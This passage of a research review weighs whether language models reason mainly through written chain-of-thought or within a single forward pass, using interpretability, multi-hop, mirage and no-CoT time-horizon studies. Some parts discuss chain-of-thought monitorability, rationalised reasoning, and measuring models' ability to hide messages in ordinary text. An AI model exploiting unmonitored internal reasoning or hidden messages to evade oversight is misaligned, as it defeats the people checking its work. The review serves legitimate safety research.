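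The third case was a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Claude ended the second line with "rabbit", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of that line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the next line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. Claude had chosen a goal internally and then written towards it over several passes.

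Lindsey and colleagues chose these cases because the method worked on them. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The cases show that a single pass can contain real intermediate steps, but not how often this happens.

### Questions that chain facts

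The Dallas question is a two-hop question, in which a model must recall one fact and use it to find another. Researchers use such questions to test for serial reasoning in a single pass, because the second lookup cannot start until the first has finished.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For the first hop, they tested whether describing Stevie Wonder as the singer of the song increased the model's internal recall of him. For the second, they tested whether increasing that recall made the model rely more on its stored information about his mother. For some types of relation, more than 80% of prompts showed signs of both hops, but on average the evidence was substantial only for the first. Larger models were better at the first hop but not clearly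 better at the second, which suggested that size alone would not fix the weakness in the second hop.

A model can also answer questions about real people from memory if some page in its training data links the first item directly to the last. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled this out by training four existing models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the 693 pairs of facts, the training data also included the combined question, such as where Russ's spouse was born. They then tested the models on combined questions about the other 243 pairs. The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly. They answered most combined questions correctly when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer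 immediately.

The order of the layers can explain at most part of the models' failure. If layer 20 stores the fact that Russ is married to Hay and layer 10 stores Hay's birthplace, the model identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace in the same pass. But if facts were stored at random depths, the two would be in the right order half the time, and the models succeeded far less often than that. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but its accuracy stayed near chance. They suspect that the network represents Hay differently as the answer to one question and as the subject of the next.

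The models did better when one of the two facts was real. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B only facts about fictional people, such as a person's favourite programming language, and then asked who had created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of facts, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing anything before the answer, even though it could answer only about 65% of the questions about the real facts on their own. No document in its training data linked the fictional person to the answer, so it must have combined the two facts internally. It also had some success when both facts were invented but appeared together in a training document or in the prompt.

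By January 2026, newer models did much better on real facts. In one type of question, the model had to name the element whose atomic number equals a person's age at death. For Nikola Tesla, who died at 86, the answer is radon. The questions linked facts that rarely appear together, and always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

| Model, answering at once | Two hops | Three hops |
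|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

For Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the prompts included a count from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave the models more positions to compute on but no useful information. Without the count, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so hidden reasoning may have raised its scores, though the chance is small. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions, which would be surprising if Gemini 3 Pro had used hidden reasoning. By comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 got about 97% of the questions right when it could write out its reasoning.

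Models were much better at looking up two facts side by side than at taking a further step that depended on the result. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 86% of the time on questions about the sum of two facts, such as an atomic number and an age at death, but only 7% of the time on similar questions about the element whose atomic number equals the sum. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy dropped from 89% to 36%. Claude Opus 4.5 answered more than 99% of single-fact questions correctly, so the extra step is easy on its own. These models lacked a reliable way to use a result later in the same pass.

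*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer model, scores much higher on serial reasoning tasks done without written steps. If GPT-6 Astra is a looped model, as press reports say, its scores may reflect the extra depth from looping, which would make them weak evidence about what a standard transformer can do in one pass.

### The argument that models match patterns

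*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) supported the view that models rely on familiar patterns. The paper tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without choosing two neighbours. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right, and accuracy on all three tasks fell to nearly zero as the problems grew.

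To test whether the models had lacked practice, the researchers trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect at problems of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones. It still failed on larger problems when it was also trained on the written steps, and when training continued long after its accuracy on familiar sizes had stopped improving.

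To explain this, Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a graph. In 7 × 49, for example, 7 × 9 gives 63, so the last digit is 3 and the carry is 6. Then 7 × 4 gives 28, and adding the carry gives 34. Each of these values is a node, with links from the values it depends on. Large pieces of a new problem's graph usually appeared more often in the training data when the model answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly. The researchers concluded that models match pieces of a calculation to pieces they have seen, without learning the general method. But the evidence is a correlation, and pieces that occur often may also be easier to compute.

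They also found that 82% of the correct answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplication problems followed written steps that contained at least one error. Correctly executing the written method cannot have produced those answers.

Some of the patterns were predictable in advance. Dziri and colleagues measured how much knowing a part X of the question reduces the uncertainty H about a part Y of the answer, using the ratio [H(Y) − H(Y|X)] / H(Y). The ratio is 1 if X determines Y and 0 if X gives no information about Y. The last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their product, and the first digits give a lot of information about the product's first digit. Models learned both patterns, and often got the first and last digits of a product right when the whole answer was wrong. The researchers thought this gave a false appearance of reasoning.

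Claude adds 36 and 59 using nearly the same two facts, the exact last digit and the rough size of the answer. Those facts are enough to determine a two-digit sum, but not the middle digits of a long product. The same kind of pattern can therefore fully solve one problem and give only a partial guess at another, so finding that a model uses patterns does not show that it cannot compute.

Dziri and colleagues also formalize the argument that errors accumulate over many steps. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability ε, and a chain that has gone wrong returns to the right value by luck with probability at most c. Then the probability s_n of being right after n steps satisfies s_n ≤ (1 − ε − c)s_{n−1} + c. If ε is 2% and c is 0.1%, the probability of being right after 200 steps is at most about 6%.

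As Dziri and colleagues acknowledge, the formula applies to any imperfect solver, including a person with a 2% error rate, so it cannot show that a solver is matching patterns. It also assumes that only luck can repair a mistake, whereas a solver that checks its work can go back and correct it. The failures show what these models had learned by 2023, not the limits of a fixed-depth architecture. Dziri and colleagues note that transformers can in principle express all three tasks, and multiplication lies in TC0.

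### The mirage experiments

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, extended the argument to written reasoning. They proposed that a chain of thought reproduces patterns of reasoning in the training data and works only as far as new questions resemble that data. To control exactly what the models had seen, they trained them from scratch to perform two operations on strings of letters. F1 moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end, so that APPLE becomes PPLEA. The model applied two operations in turn and wrote down the intermediate string.

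The model was always right on the combinations it was trained on. When training covered every pair of operations except F2 followed by F2, it answered 0.01% of cases with that pair correctly, although its intermediate step was correct every time.

For example, the researchers trained another model only on F1 followed by F2, then asked it to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC for the first step. A second F1 would have returned the string to HUSP, but the model applied F2, as in its training, and answered HFCU. When they asked a different model to apply F1 and F2 in the opposite order, its written step was always wrong, but its answer was always right because F1 and F2 give the same result in either order.

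Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five. The models in these experiments had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues then repeated the tests on two existing models after training them further on the same kind of data. On the new combination of operations, Llama 3 8B scored 8.5% and Qwen3 14B scored 0.01%. Both had perfect scores on two operations, the only number they had been trained on, but scored zero on one operation and at most 0.26% on three.

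Some of these tests were impossible to pass. In one, the model saw only F1 in training and then had to apply F2, which no reasoner could have worked out from the data. The test with the missing pair was fairer, because the model had seen both operations. But F1 had followed F2 in every training example that began with F2, so always applying F1 after F2 fitted the data as well as the intended rule did. A person would probably have chosen the intended rule, so the failure still counts against these models. But it shows what a model learns from a very narrow set of examples, and general models train on far more varied ones. A small amount of variety also had a large effect. In a further round of training, the models quickly learned a new combination that made up about 0.015% of the data.

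Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem that sets an upper limit on the average loss on test questions. The limit is the average loss in training, plus 2BΔ, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. B is the largest possible loss on a question, and Δ measures how much the training and test questions differ, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If they have no overlap, the limit is at least 2B, more than the largest possible loss. The theorem therefore allows reasoning to fail completely in such cases, but it doesn't show that reasoning must fail on unfamiliar problems. It also holds for any learning system, whether or not it writes out its reasoning.

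The size of the models is another reason for caution. The largest had 14 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as the model that Nye and colleagues gave a scratchpad in 2021. Zhao and colleagues found that, among the sizes they tested, larger models learned familiar patterns faster but did no better on unfamiliar ones. It is hard to test in the same way whether this continues at much larger sizes. As they point out, developers do not disclose the training data of commercial models, so outsiders cannot measure how far a new question is from it.

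### New mathematics

Mathematical research can test AI systems on problems whose answers could not have been in their training data. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and proved VP ≠ VNP. Both questions had been open, so the companies' AI systems had no earlier solution to recall or lightly adapt.

This rules out the simplest form of the pattern-matching view. It also means that the conclusion of *Faith and Fate* no longer holds for current systems, because a new proof has to combine familiar steps into a long argument. GPT-3 and GPT-4 could not reliably combine steps in this way even for multiplication.

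A weaker version of the view may still be right, in which each step of a new proof resembles steps in the training data and only their selection and order are new. But much of human mathematics also combines known techniques in new ways, so pattern matching in this sense would not be a limitation. A supporter of the mirage hypothesis could also argue that the proofs were closer to the training data than they looked. But without a way to measure that distance before the model attempts a problem, supporters can explain any success by calling the problem familiar and any failure by calling it unfamiliar, and the hypothesis can't be used to make predictions about large models.

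The proofs give little support to the claim that a single pass accounts for most of a language model's abilities. OpenAI's reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, so a successful proof is evidence about the network and its written reasoning together and doesn't show how much each contributed. A list of proofs also omits the failed attempts, which matter for judging how reliably a system handles unfamiliar problems.

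### Short chains and small models

The internal chains that researchers have traced are short. In one, Claude went from Dallas to Texas to Austin. In another, it added 4 and 5 to get 9, then multiplied by 3 to get 27. On questions that require recalling a chain of facts, Gemini 3 Pro managed three hops about a third of the time and failed at four. A proof or a long program can require hundreds of dependent steps, and none of this evidence shows a single pass completing close to that many.

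The chains might be longer than they appear. The tracing method does not explain why an attention head attends to a particular position, so it misses steps that work by redirecting attention. Chains of recalled facts may also be an unusually hard test, since the network must retrieve each fact from its weights, and the layers must do so in the right order. Balesni and colleagues note that in the situations that matter most for safety, many of the relevant facts might already be in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 did handle more hops when the prompt supplied the facts.

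Results from smaller or older models have been a poor guide to newer ones. In 2024, Yang and colleagues found that larger models were not clearly better at the second hop. In the later test, GPT-4 answered fewer than one in ten two-hop questions, while Gemini 3 Pro answered more than half. Size and training methods both changed between those models, so the comparison does not show which caused the improvement.

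The encouraging results from small models may not carry over to general language models either. The transformers that Liu and colleagues trained, like those Merrill and Sabharwal trained on the cup problem, could use all their layers for a single task and had plenty of data for it. A general language model may learn the same shortcuts, a less reliable version of them, or none at all.

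## The case that it depends on the task

A third position holds that neither written reasoning nor the single pass drives capability in general, and that how much each contributes depends on how many steps the task requires in sequence. It accepts both the theorems about fixed depth, which concern problems with long chains of dependent steps, and the best evidence for the single pass, which comes from problems with short chains. If the longest chain fits within the model's layers, writing the steps out should add little. If it doesn't fit, accuracy should collapse without written steps and recover with them.

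The gain from a chain of thought should therefore vary widely between kinds of task. Within one kind, it should grow with the number of steps that depend on earlier ones.

### Gains by type of task in 2024

The broadest comparison of task types predates most reasoning models. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared CoT with answering directly. Across 1,218 comparisons, CoT raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

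The researchers then tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. Gains reached 66.9 percentage points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. There was little or no gain on questions about common sense or reading comprehension. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, up to 95% of the total gain came from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

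Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution to find out which part CoT helps with. For example, if a count of 48 people is 20% too high, the plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and the execution is calculating the answer, 40. The models first wrote such plans as short programs or logical formulas. On many datasets, answering directly from the plan gave only a small part of CoT's benefit, and the models needed to work through the plan in writing to do well. Having ordinary software execute the plan usually worked even better. CoT therefore helped mostly with carrying out steps and keeping track of the results, as the serial account predicts.

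But a symbolic task need not be serial. Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it translates naturally into an agreed formal system, so 12 × 4 counts even though it takes very few steps. CoT also gave no overall gain on MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that each require several linked facts. The 2024 results are therefore better evidence that the benefit depends on the task than that it depends on serial depth.

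### Whether the pattern holds for reasoning models

Sprague and colleagues prompted models to reason. Developers have since trained models to reason at length, and some of these models have a setting that turns reasoning off, so researchers can compare the same network with and without it.

Step-by-step reasoning still helps greatly with mathematics. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 63% on the 2024 AIME with reasoning on and 24% with it off. But even with reasoning off, the model wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per problem, including many instances of "wait", so 24% probably overstates what it could do in a single pass without written steps.

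In *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (2025), Qwen3 models answered single questions about equally well with and without step-by-step reasoning, but reasoning clearly helped them combine the answers to linked questions. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises a benchmark with 72 domains in which reasoning brings little or no benefit, mostly simple factual and general-knowledge questions.

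Newer evidence on factual questions contradicts part of this view. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) gave two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B questions from two datasets, most of which required a single fact. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured how often at least one was right. Reasoning raised this figure for every model on both datasets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. The gains were no larger on questions labelled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning than on simple ones, although few questions had these labels and the estimates were imprecise.

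Recalling one fact has no obvious chain of dependent steps, so the theory based on serial structure did not predict this gain in recall. A defender of the theory could reply that finding a poorly stored fact takes a search with several steps, but that makes the theory hard to test unless someone can measure the length of the search independently.

Character-level puzzles, such as finding the longest string in a list, are symbolic, but many need few steps that depend on earlier ones. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% on such tasks without thinking and 81.9% with it, when the prompt contained one worked example. The 2024 finding still holds for mathematics and for questions with several linked steps, but "symbolic" is too broad a description of the tasks that benefit from step-by-step reasoning, and factual recall can benefit too.

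### A test of serial depth

Kurtulush (August 2026) tested the serial account more directly in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, assigning five benchmarks to three complexity classes and predicting the effect of CoT from the class. The classes are TC0, L and the P-complete problems. L contains the problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, and it lies between TC0 and P.

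Kurtulush chose three models from 2024 that have no hidden reasoning phase. For direct answers, the study limited them to 32 tokens on most benchmarks, 64 on MATH and 256 on HumanEval, where the model has to write a Python function. With CoT, they could write up to 2,048 tokens. The table gives per cent accuracy without CoT, then with it.

| Benchmark | Assigned class | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
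|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | P-complete | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | P-complete | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | L | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | TC0 | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | TC0 | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |

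Chain of thought (CoT) added 54 to 68 points on the two mathematics benchmarks and at most 4.6 on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. CoT still added about 60 to 65 points on GSM8K when Kurtulush replaced the names and numbers in the problems, so memorised answers do not explain the gain there. Memorisation could explain some of the high scores on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, because both benchmarks were probably in the models' training data.

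The HumanEval results are harder to interpret. CoT raised two models' scores but lowered the smallest model's by 28.7 points, and Kurtulush does not explain the drop. A program is itself a series of written steps, so the comparison is really between writing code immediately and explaining it first.

Kurtulush had also predicted, before collecting most of the data, that CoT would lower accuracy on the TC0 benchmarks, but it did not. An early draft mistakenly reported a drop because the scoring program took the first standalone capital letter from A to D as the model's answer. When a model listed the options before choosing, the program recorded A.

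The most informative result comes from comparing problems within a benchmark. On MATH, Kurtulush estimated each problem's depth by counting equations. Qwen-2.5-32B's accuracy without CoT fell from 45.5% on problems of depth one to 15.4% at depth seven or more, while accuracy with CoT fell only from 88.3% to 82.7%. On GSM8K, accuracy without CoT fell from 54.2% to 7.1%, though the deepest group had only 14 problems. If the deeper problems were harder in every way, accuracy with CoT should also have fallen steeply.

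Kurtulush reports the same decline for HumanEval, but those figures look wrong. Their average, weighted by the number of problems at each depth, is 15.9%. The paper withdraws that score in its appendix because of a scoring error and gives a corrected score of 62.2%.

Depth also explains only part of the gap on the mathematics benchmarks. Even on problems of depth one, CoT added about 43 points. Either the depth counts leave out much of the work within each step, or writing out the steps helps for reasons other than depth.

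### Whether a benchmark can be P-complete

Strictly speaking, GSM8K cannot be P-complete, because P-completeness is a property of problems with infinitely many inputs and GSM8K is a finite list of questions that take two to eight steps each. A very shallow circuit could store all the answers. Even without stored answers, a network with a fixed number of layers could carry out eight steps of arithmetic on numbers of limited size.

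The P-complete label would be doubtful even if GSM8K had unlimited questions. Kurtulush models GSM8K as a chain of functions, each applied to the previous one's result. If the input lists each function as a table, a computer can follow the chain by storing only the current value and its place in the chain. That takes logarithmic memory, so the problem is in L, the class that Kurtulush assigns to HumanEval. It could be P-complete only if L equals P, which few theorists expect.

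The theorem behind the study does not apply at this scale either. Chen, Peng and Wu's result on function composition rules out composing k functions with k layers only when H·d·p ≤ n^(2^(−4k)), where H is the number of attention heads per layer, d the length of each head's vectors, p the bits per number and n the length of the prompt. Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers, and its H·d·p is 28 × 128 × 16 = 57,344. The theorem therefore guarantees failure only for prompts of at least 57,344^(2^112) tokens, or about 10^(10^34.4). Kurtulush acknowledges this and treats the theorem only as motivation.

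The study's labels also failed a check. Kurtulush had another model, Gemma-2-27B, sort 964 questions by the kind of computation they needed. Its agreement with the study's labels was 0.293, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, short of the 0.7 target. Kurtulush argues that relabelling doesn't change the broader classes. That is true for ARC-Challenge, whose old and new labels are both in TC0, but not for HumanEval, where Gemma put most questions in the same category as GSM8K.

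Problems can still be ranked by roughly how many dependent steps they take. This ranking supports the claim that accuracy without written steps falls as chains get longer, but it doesn't predict the length at which a given model will fail, which varies between models. Qwen-2.5-32B answered 39.9% of GSM8K questions correctly without written steps, compared with 23.1% for the 7B version, and models released since 2024 can do much more without them. Whether a problem needs written steps therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

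### Tasks where writing lowers accuracy

The serial account can explain why written steps would be useless on shallow tasks, but not why they would do harm, since a model could in principle ignore its own text. But *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) found that written steps did harm on three kinds of task. The study used tasks on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they think in words.

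In the first task, a model received 15 strings of letters generated by a hidden set of rules and had to judge whether a new string followed the same rules. CoT reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 87.5% to 64.4%. Most of the other models lost less, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained slightly. On a subset of the problems, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o answering directly scored 94%. Because these are different models, reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

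Another task was to pick out a face from five candidates that all matched the same description of race, gender, age, hair and eye colour, so describing those features could not tell them apart. All six models tested did worse with CoT, although one model's drop could have been chance.

In the third task, GPT-4o learned labels for ten vehicles over repeated rounds with feedback. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while each vehicle's unique colour identified it exactly. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 rounds to label every vehicle correctly when it answered directly, and 12.5 with CoT. With CoT, it stalled at about eight correct labels out of ten, the score it would get by following the 80% rule. The correct labels were all in its prompt, but Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning in words made it rely on the general rule instead.

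CoT did not consistently harm performance on three other tasks that people do worse at after deliberating. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting logical contradictions, one of the three tasks, from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of sentences, but some models lost accuracy on the same task. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) describe the effects on the three tasks as mixed in the conference version of their paper.

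Reasoning models still show similar losses. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped with questions about social intent but hurt on some trick questions about physics, because models reasoned their way from a correct first answer to a wrong one. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), longer reasoning was associated with failure on questions about other people's beliefs. Harder questions could lead to both longer reasoning and more failures, but limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the failures, which suggests that length itself caused some of them.

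Serial depth can therefore predict many of the gains from CoT but not the losses. Predicting the losses also requires knowing whether the task suits verbal reasoning, and whether writing out the reasoning leads the model to use a worse method than it would have used without CoT.

### Computation and rationalisation

Written steps may play different roles in different tasks. Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, distinguish two roles. In CoT-as-computation, the model needs the text to work out the answer. In CoT-as-rationalisation, the model can reach the answer without the text, which may then be a plausible justification for a conclusion it has already reached.

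Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that the written steps become a necessary part of the computation on sufficiently hard tasks, while on simple ones they may be rationalisation. For example, a model can write out the carrying in 29 + 57 after it has computed 86. But if its layers can complete only a few dozen dependent steps, it could not compute the result of a thousand such steps before writing any of them out.

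A model that could answer without writing out steps may still use the steps it writes, much as a person who can add two numbers mentally may do it on paper. Li and colleagues note that a model may also depend on its chain of thought and still do relevant reasoning that it never puts into words. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, suggests thinking of the text as a scratchpad for memory and planning rather than a full account of the model's reasoning.

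Fewer tasks require written steps as models improve. Once a newer model can do a task in one pass, the steps that an older model had to write become optional, even if the newer model still writes them.

### Where the three positions part

The three positions give different answers to four questions that researchers can test separately.

| Question | Written steps are essential | The single pass does most of the work | It depends on the task |
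|---|---|---|---|
| How much can one pass do now? | Only short chains of dependent steps, because depth is fixed | Most of what models can do, and more with each generation | Enough for shallow tasks, up to a depth that varies by model |
| Why do written steps help? | They add serial computation | They draw out abilities and knowledge the network already has | They add serial computation on deep tasks and work in other ways, if at all, on shallow ones |
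| Are the written steps the ones that produce the answer? | Yes on hard problems, since the model has no other route | Often not | More often as the task gets harder for the model |
| Does serial work have to be in text? | Yes, for long chains in a standard transformer | No for short chains, which the layers already handle | Only when the chain is too long for the architecture |

Someone can accept one answer in a column without accepting the rest. For example, they could agree with the first position about depth and still expect a looped model to run the steps internally.

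## How much models can do without writing anything down

The three positions differ first on how much a model can do when it must answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning. Since late 2025, several groups have measured this ability, called no-CoT performance, by how long the same tasks take people.

### Turning scores into minutes

The groups use a method that METR developed for models that reason and use tools. They collect questions of varying difficulty, estimate how long a person would take over each one, and record which ones a model gets right. Models usually do worse on questions that take people longer, so the researchers fit a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results:

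p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the predicted success rate on questions that take a person time t, and b sets how steeply success falls as t increases. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half. For example, a model with h = 3 minutes and b = 0.7 should get about 68% of one-minute questions right and about 30% of ten-minute questions.

The minutes measure how long a question takes a person, not how long the model runs. A model with a horizon of three minutes may still answer some questions that take a person longer.

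To measure a no-CoT horizon, researchers must also stop the model from reasoning in text. They tell it to give only the answer, and they can restrict its output to a fixed format. This works best for questions with very short answers. A model that has to write a program can reason in the comments, so researchers cannot be sure it worked without written steps.

In December 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt applied the method to mathematics problems and estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, answering immediately, had a 50% time horizon of about 3.5 minutes.

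### Think Fast

Greenblatt then joined a larger and broader study, Think Fast. Ward, Gould and Woodruff summarised its results in June 2026 in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The team tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. The questions covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge, the use of software tools, and skills that matter for safety, such as hiding messages in ordinary text.

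The team defined human time as the average time a person needs with a calculator, paper and pencil. It used measured times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest after seeing examples of human times.

Because those estimates could be wrong, the team also measured difficulty using OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. The model tried each question eight times, and the team recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. This measure is closer to a count of written steps, although a model may write more steps than a problem requires. Using the shortest successful attempt removes some of that excess.

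GPT-5.5 had the longest horizon, about three minutes or 1,500 of o3-mini's reasoning tokens. Since 2019, the horizon had doubled every 373 days when measured in minutes and every 437 days when measured in tokens. These rates are fairly close, so the growth does not depend on the estimates of human time. The rate also changed little when Ward and colleagues used only questions with measured human times, dropped any single model or included longer tasks. Within individual subject areas, the doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days.

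The estimate for GPT-5.5 itself is much less certain. The team repeated the analysis 10,000 times, each time with a new random sample of benchmarks, questions and answers, and got a 95% interval of 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Models do very well on some benchmarks and very badly on others, so the estimate depends heavily on which benchmarks are in the sample. The interval for the doubling time in minutes is also wide, from 167 to 691 days.

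The team extended the trend to forecast a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and about 25 minutes by 2030. Even a rate at the slow end of the interval would give almost 10 minutes by 2030.

### GPT-6 Astra and the missing long tasks

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three months later, and the Think Fast team tested it on 37 of the benchmarks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. At the old rate of growth, going from 3 minutes to 15 would have taken about 2.4 years, and going from 3 to 40 about 3.8 years.

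The benchmarks were too easy to give a precise figure. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5. Estimating where success falls to 50% requires questions that the model mostly fails because they are long, and the benchmarks had few of these. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the best fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. When the team resampled the data, the median was 7.2 hours and the interval had no useful upper limit.

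The team therefore added ten benchmarks that do not exist. It assumed that they contained tasks taking people between 2 and 96 hours, and that Astra would get every one wrong. The best fit then dropped from 2.5 hours to 18.7 minutes. The two fitted curves predict the following success rates:

| Human time | Real benchmarks only | With ten hypothetical benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 80% | 84% |
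| 10 minutes | 68% | 59% |
| 1 hour | 56% | 34% |
| 8 hours | 42% | 14% |
| 96 hours | 27% | 4% |

The curve in the middle column predicts that a model could immediately answer more than a quarter of the questions that take a person 96 hours. That is hard to believe, so the curve must be wrong for long tasks, which is a good reason to add some failures. But the curve in the right-hand column does not fit the added failures well either, since it predicts 14% success on eight-hour tasks, where the team had set the score to zero.

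Nothing in the data determines how many hypothetical benchmarks to add. The team chose ten to balance the ten that Astra had nearly perfected, and then tried other numbers. If the shortest hypothetical tasks take four hours, the estimates are:

| Hypothetical benchmarks | Median horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 hours | 9.9 minutes to 219 hours |
| 3 | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
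| 10 | 24 minutes | 8.4 minutes to 1.2 hours |
| 20 | 19 minutes | 7.5 to 47 minutes |

The choice can therefore change the median by a factor of almost four. The lower ends of the intervals vary much less, between 7.5 and 10 minutes, and all of them are above the 7 minutes the team had forecast for 2028. Another method, which leaves out the benchmarks with no variation in Astra's scores instead of adding new ones, gives 9.2 minutes. This is probably an underestimate, because it excludes the tasks on which Astra did best. So the evidence that Astra beat the forecast is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of minutes.

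The time at which success falls to 80% depends less on the ten invented tasks, because the suite has plenty of questions of that length. It is 1 minute with the real benchmarks alone and 1.5 minutes with the invented tasks included. Astra's immediate answers are therefore at least 80% reliable only on very short questions.

Only 16 of the 37 individual benchmarks gave a usable horizon, and these also varied widely, from 15 seconds to 2.6 hours. The post gives their median as two to three minutes and recommends comparing that with GPT-5.5's three minutes, but the median of the values in its table is about four minutes. Neither median can be fairly compared with GPT-5.5's overall horizon, because both leave out the benchmarks on which Astra scored nearly perfectly.

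### Where Astra improved

Comparing scores on the same benchmarks avoids the problem of the missing tasks. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37, and its average score was 19.5 percentage points higher, though the gains varied widely from one benchmark to another.

| Benchmark, answering at once | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (finding the hidden rule in coloured grids) | 28% | 92% |
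| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1% | 55% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| N-hop lookup | 63% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 64% | 89% |
| A-level exam questions, multiple choice | 81% | 89% |
| KenKen (number grids with arithmetic clues) | 3% | 15% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

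Following ten hops in the n-hop task takes only four rounds if the solver combines them in pairs, and by the formula of Sanford and colleagues five layers are enough. Astra's perfect score on chains of up to ten lookups therefore need not have required long serial reasoning, although it looks like the strongest evidence of such reasoning in a single pass. The score could reflect better learning, greater depth or both. GPT-5.5 probably failed on this task because it had not learned a reliable method, since a large model has far more than five layers.

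Sudoku and KenKen are different because every cell restricts several others. A solver often has to try a value, follow its consequences and go back if they lead to a contradiction. Nobody knows a general shortcut that avoids this search on large grids. The serial view predicts Astra's low scores on these puzzles, although the scores could also be low because such puzzles are rare in its training data. Crosswords are harder to explain this way because a single clue takes few steps. Weak recall or trouble with spelling may matter more than depth.

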